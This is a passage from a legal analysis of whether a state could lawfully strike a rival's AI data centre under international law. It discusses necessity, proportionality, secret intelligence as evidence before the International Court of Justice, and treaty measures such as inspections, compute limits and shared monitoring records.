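Even if State A managed to prove an armed attack, it would still have to show that destroying the building was necessary. The lack of earlier complaints counted against the United States in *Oil Platforms*, so State A would be wise to tell State B what it suspects and ask for an inspection before striking.

State A might reasonably fear that a warning would lead the company to move the model or finish it sooner, but a protest need not take months. The draft treaty would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, and inspectors could enter a site within 24 hours of an order. State A could set similar deadlines in a diplomatic note. If State B refused to let anyone in, its refusal would be one of the few pieces of evidence State A could safely show the judges.

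State A would also have to explain why milder measures would not be enough. Under the draft treaty, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. Corn and Jensen think a state could also corrupt a rival's training data in ways that probably would not count as a use of force, though some operations might still be unlawful intervention. If State A had the means to do this, it would have more difficulty showing that a missile strike was necessary.

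The strike must also be able to stop the threat. If the company kept a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, it could resume training on other machines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms and distributed computing will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing AI. State A could reply that a delay of some months was worthwhile because it gave time to negotiate. The judges might accept that in principle, but State A would need evidence about the backups, which it would probably lack.

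### Proportionality when nothing has happened yet

In *Oil Platforms* the Court could compare the American operation with the damage to one warship. State A has suffered no damage, so it would want the Court to compare its strike with the harm it expected. If that harm is human extinction, almost any amount of force would look proportionate, including a nuclear strike, and the test would put almost no limit on force.

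The judges would more likely ask how much force it took to stop this training run, and what else that force destroyed. That fits Roscini's version of the test, which is whether the purpose of defending against the attack justifies the manner and effects of the response. A single strike on an isolated building might pass. State A would have more difficulty if it also bombed power stations, chip factories and the company's other sites, because the Court may consider a whole campaign when it assesses one part of it.

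Much of the harm from a strike on a data centre could occur far from the building. Moffet and Travers recall that a fire at one data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. Hospitals or water companies may depend on the same servers as an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, but this would not help customers whose data was stored there.

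State B might also strike back, and it could do so lawfully if the first strike was itself an armed attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a missile strike on a rival's data centre could risk nuclear escalation, particularly if AI projects became so well protected that only missiles could still threaten them.

### What State A could disclose, and to whom

Giving the Court all its evidence would be State A's best chance of proving what the company was doing, but State B would receive a copy and might learn from it how to hide the next project. Unlike in the earlier cases, the evidence may also include the company's training methods, which a state would not want to circulate if it really believed they could produce an uncontrollable machine. Arnold makes the related point that spying could help a state copy its rival's project as well as watch it.

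State A would be more tempted to disclose only part of its evidence. It could release the images and shipment records, which reveal little about its sources, and withhold the intercepts and the informant's reports. But the images and records are the weakest evidence of the project's purpose. The Court might also distrust extracts, as it did in *Corfu Channel*, and intelligence reports without names or dates, as it did in *Congo v. Uganda*.

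State A could instead show the secret material to allied governments, or to a panel of respected engineers from neutral countries who would publish their conclusions. This could win diplomatic support, but in court State B would object that it could not check the panel's work. The panel would help State A more if it explained its standard of proof and methods as well as its conclusions.

State A could also deposit a sealed copy of its evidence with a neutral body before the strike. This would prove that State A had not invented its reasons afterwards, though not that the accusation was true. It could matter a great deal if State A turned out to be wrong and pleaded an honest and reasonable mistake. No judgment has dealt with such an arrangement, so how much weight the Court would give it is a guess.

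If State A stayed silent, it would protect its sources but almost certainly lose on the facts. Some governments would accept that loss. Others could use their secret leads before the strike to look for purchase contracts, customs records or a former employee who has moved abroad.

### Whether the standard would restrain anyone

Green's argument that a known standard of proof would discourage abuse seems to apply well to suspected AI projects, because their outward signs are ambiguous. Arnold worries that each side may strike first because it thinks the other is about to. An official who has to prepare a file for judges may at least notice that two reports came from the same manager.

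A government planning a strike could reasonably expect never to face the Court. *The Oil Platforms Case* observes that states brought many more cases involving force after *Nicaragua*, but the first of them to end in a judgment on the merits was *Oil Platforms*, seventeen years later. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries most of these proposals concern, has a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction.

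The standard may still have some influence outside court, because a government needs evidence when it asks allies for bases or defends itself in the Security Council. But allied governments were reluctant to call the strikes on Iran unlawful, which suggests this influence is modest.

Another objection is that waiting for proof could be fatal. Arnold warns that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within "minutes, hours, or days", faster than any intelligence service could confirm it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the process at months to years. On that timetable, State A could protest, demand an inspection and collect evidence before deciding whether to strike.

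The objection is weaker than it sounds, even if the process is fast. The Court applies its standard of proof years after the event, so the standard cannot physically stop a strike. A government that was sure everyone would otherwise die would presumably strike, lose the case and pay compensation. But this also means the standard has the least effect on the most frightened governments, which are also the most likely to strike by mistake. It probably influences officials most when they are unsure and have some time, which may be the usual situation.

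But if a treaty allowed action only after a council had examined the evidence, a slow procedure could do real damage. The draft treaty sets deadlines to address this danger, and Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement can prevent a state from acting when it believes its security requires it.

### What states could agree in advance

Many of State A's difficulties arise because it must collect evidence about a building its opponent controls. States could reduce these difficulties by agreeing beforehand on what records to keep. The International Atomic Energy Agency already receives encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors at nuclear sites. If monitoring equipment in data centres sent similar records to a neutral body, the records would survive a strike, and neither side could alter them afterwards.

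A treaty could also replace the question judges would find hardest, which is whether a model would have become superintelligent. Experts may never agree on that, but they can count operations. If the treaty set a limit of, say, 10^24 operations, State A would need to prove only that the company had exceeded it. The limit would have to fall over time, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

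The draft would also help with evidence from human sources. It protects people from retaliation if they report violations, and offers them and their families asylum. An engineer who was safe abroad could testify under his own name, and State B's lawyers could question him.

The inspection rules have a serious gap, however, because an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, which matter most to the other.

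The draft's rules on evidence are also thin. It does not define "credible evidence", which sounds less strict than the clear and convincing evidence that the Court's judgments probably require. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The same Executive Council then reviews the action, so the United States or China could judge its own strike. The version on the book's website at least requires the council to report to all the parties.

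The draft's article on disputes is partly modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to refer cases to the International Court of Justice, but the draft refers disputes to the council instead. A clause accepting the Court's jurisdiction would remove the obstacle that stopped Sudan from suing over Al-Shifa. States could also add that refusing an inspection counts as evidence against the refusing state, which would give judges clearer grounds for an adverse inference than they had in *Bosnia v. Serbia*.

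An arbitration panel might handle secret evidence better than the Court, because the two states could write the panel's rules themselves and let neutral experts examine the evidence under seal. They could also set the standard of proof instead of having to infer it from the Court's judgments.

Such an agreement would still not make every strike lawful. The draft provides that its parties will not treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, which might count as advance consent between them. But it is doubtful how far a state can consent to future attacks on itself, and Article 103 of the Charter gives it priority over other treaties. A country that never joined would not have consented at all. If it exceeded the training limit, the members could prove that it had, but they would still need to show an armed attack or obtain authorisation from the Security Council.

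Scher and colleagues concede that governments still lack the political will for the full agreement, and suggest starting with transparency measures. Two rivals could exchange sealed records from their largest data centres without accepting any limit on training. State B has as much reason to want this as State A, because the records might be its only quick way to prove that a suspicious building was only running a chatbot.
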